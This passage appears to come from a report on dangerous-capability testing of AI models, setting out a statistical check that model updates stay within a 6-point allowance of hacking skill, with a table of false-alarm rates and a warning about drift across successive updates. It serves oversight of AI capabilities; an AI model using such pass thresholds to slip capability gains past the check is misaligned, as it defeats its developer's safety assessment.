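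The developer can use the 6 points for later updates to improve the model without a full assessment each time. Before each update, it runs the old and new helpful-only versions on the same tasks. Since the two versions are closely related, most of the noise from the choice of tasks cancels out. With *n* runs of each, the measured difference has a standard deviation of about $4\sqrt{2/n}$ points. The update passes if the upper 95% confidence bound for the gain is below 6 points.

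| Runs of each version | Standard deviation of the difference | The measured gain must be below | Chance that an update with no real gain passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 points | 1.8 points | 77% |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 96% |
| 20 | 1.3 | 3.9 | 99.9% |

With only five runs, almost a quarter of harmless updates would trigger a full assessment. More runs reduce these false alarms, and an update that really adds 6 points still has only a 5% chance of passing.

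The developer must compare every update with the version it froze in March. Suppose it makes four updates that each add 3 points. If it compared each update only with the previous version, using 20 runs, each would pass about 75% of the time, and the model could end up 12 points stronger. The second update is already 6 points stronger than the March version, so it would almost certainly fail a comparison with that version.

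The developer should run the same comparison when it adds new tools or raises the reasoning limit, even though the weights haven't changed. The 6-point allowance covers only hacking skill, so the developer should also repeat its behavioural tests whenever it changes the weights.
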